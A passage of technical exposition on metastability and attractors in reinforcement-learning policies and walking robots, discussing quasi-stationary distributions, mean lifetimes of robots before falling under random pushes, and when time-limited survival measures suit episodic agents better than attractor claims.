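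Méléard and Villemonais also prove that a process with finitely many live states has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if there is some length of time after which it could be in any live state, whichever live state it started from. Once the process has settled into that distribution, the chance of failure is the same at every step, so testers are then right to assume a constant failure rate when they calculate how many falls a clean test can rule out.

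Researchers who study walking robots call such behavior *metastable*. Byl and Tedrake (2009) argue in *Metastable Walking Machines* that a robot that walks for a very long time but must eventually fall is neither stable nor unstable in the usual sense. One of their examples is a rimless wheel with eight spokes rolling down a slope. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it settles at a fixed speed. When the slope varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel is certain to stop eventually, after 643,600 steps on average.

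Talele and Byl applied the same method to their trained two-legged robot, with a strong push in 60 percent of gait cycles. The robot lasted about 32 cycles on average before falling when its policy had been trained without pushes, and about 10,467 when it had been trained with them. The average also depends on when in the cycle the pushes can occur. In another test of the second policy, with a push in only 2 percent of cycles, allowing pushes at the very start of the cycle reduced the mean lifetime from 958,000 cycles to 4,900.

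### Whether the notion applies to episodic agents

A fixed policy and its environment form a dynamical system, so attractors can be used to describe the policy's long-run behavior. Dash finds attractors in systems with episode endings, as do Li and colleagues, but part of what they find comes from those endings. Under Dash's convention, the alternating policy in the corridor would count as converging to the goal, and the memory loops depend partly on the resets. Both results fit the mathematical definition of an attractor, but that doesn't mean the policy would behave this way without episode endings or resets.

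A stricter position applies the notion of an attractor only to the system without endings. This is right for the corridor but excludes too much when a policy will also be reset in use. A game-playing agent that keeps its memory between games may always operate under the conditions that Li and colleagues studied, so its ability to recover from a disturbance there is a real and useful property. Removing the endings also doesn't help with the tilting robot, because the physics, not the training setup, makes it fall.

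The remaining option is to stop testing for an attractor and report only what happens within a stated time, such as the probability of surviving 1,000 steps or the number of steps spent at the goal. This works well for the tilting robot and for a chaotic Walker, since neither measure requires the system to settle. But the runs need to include pushes, because an undisturbed run doesn't show whether a policy would return to its goal after a push or merely stays there. In an undisturbed 100-step run from cell 1 of the corridor, for example, the staying policy and the idle policy both spend 98 steps at the goal.

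A time-limited test can fail to show that a policy will always recover from certain pushes. Talele and Byl calculated an infinite mean lifetime for their more robust policy when it received only forward pushes of 600 newtons, at two points in the gait cycle, and the same was true for backward pushes alone. Within their model, the robot would always recover, so the claim that it has an attractor without falls is correct and more informative than any survival rate. With both kinds of push, the mean lifetime was 32,260 cycles and no such attractor existed. A claim that a policy has an attractor should therefore specify which disturbances it covers, and a time-limited measure is better when nobody can bound them.
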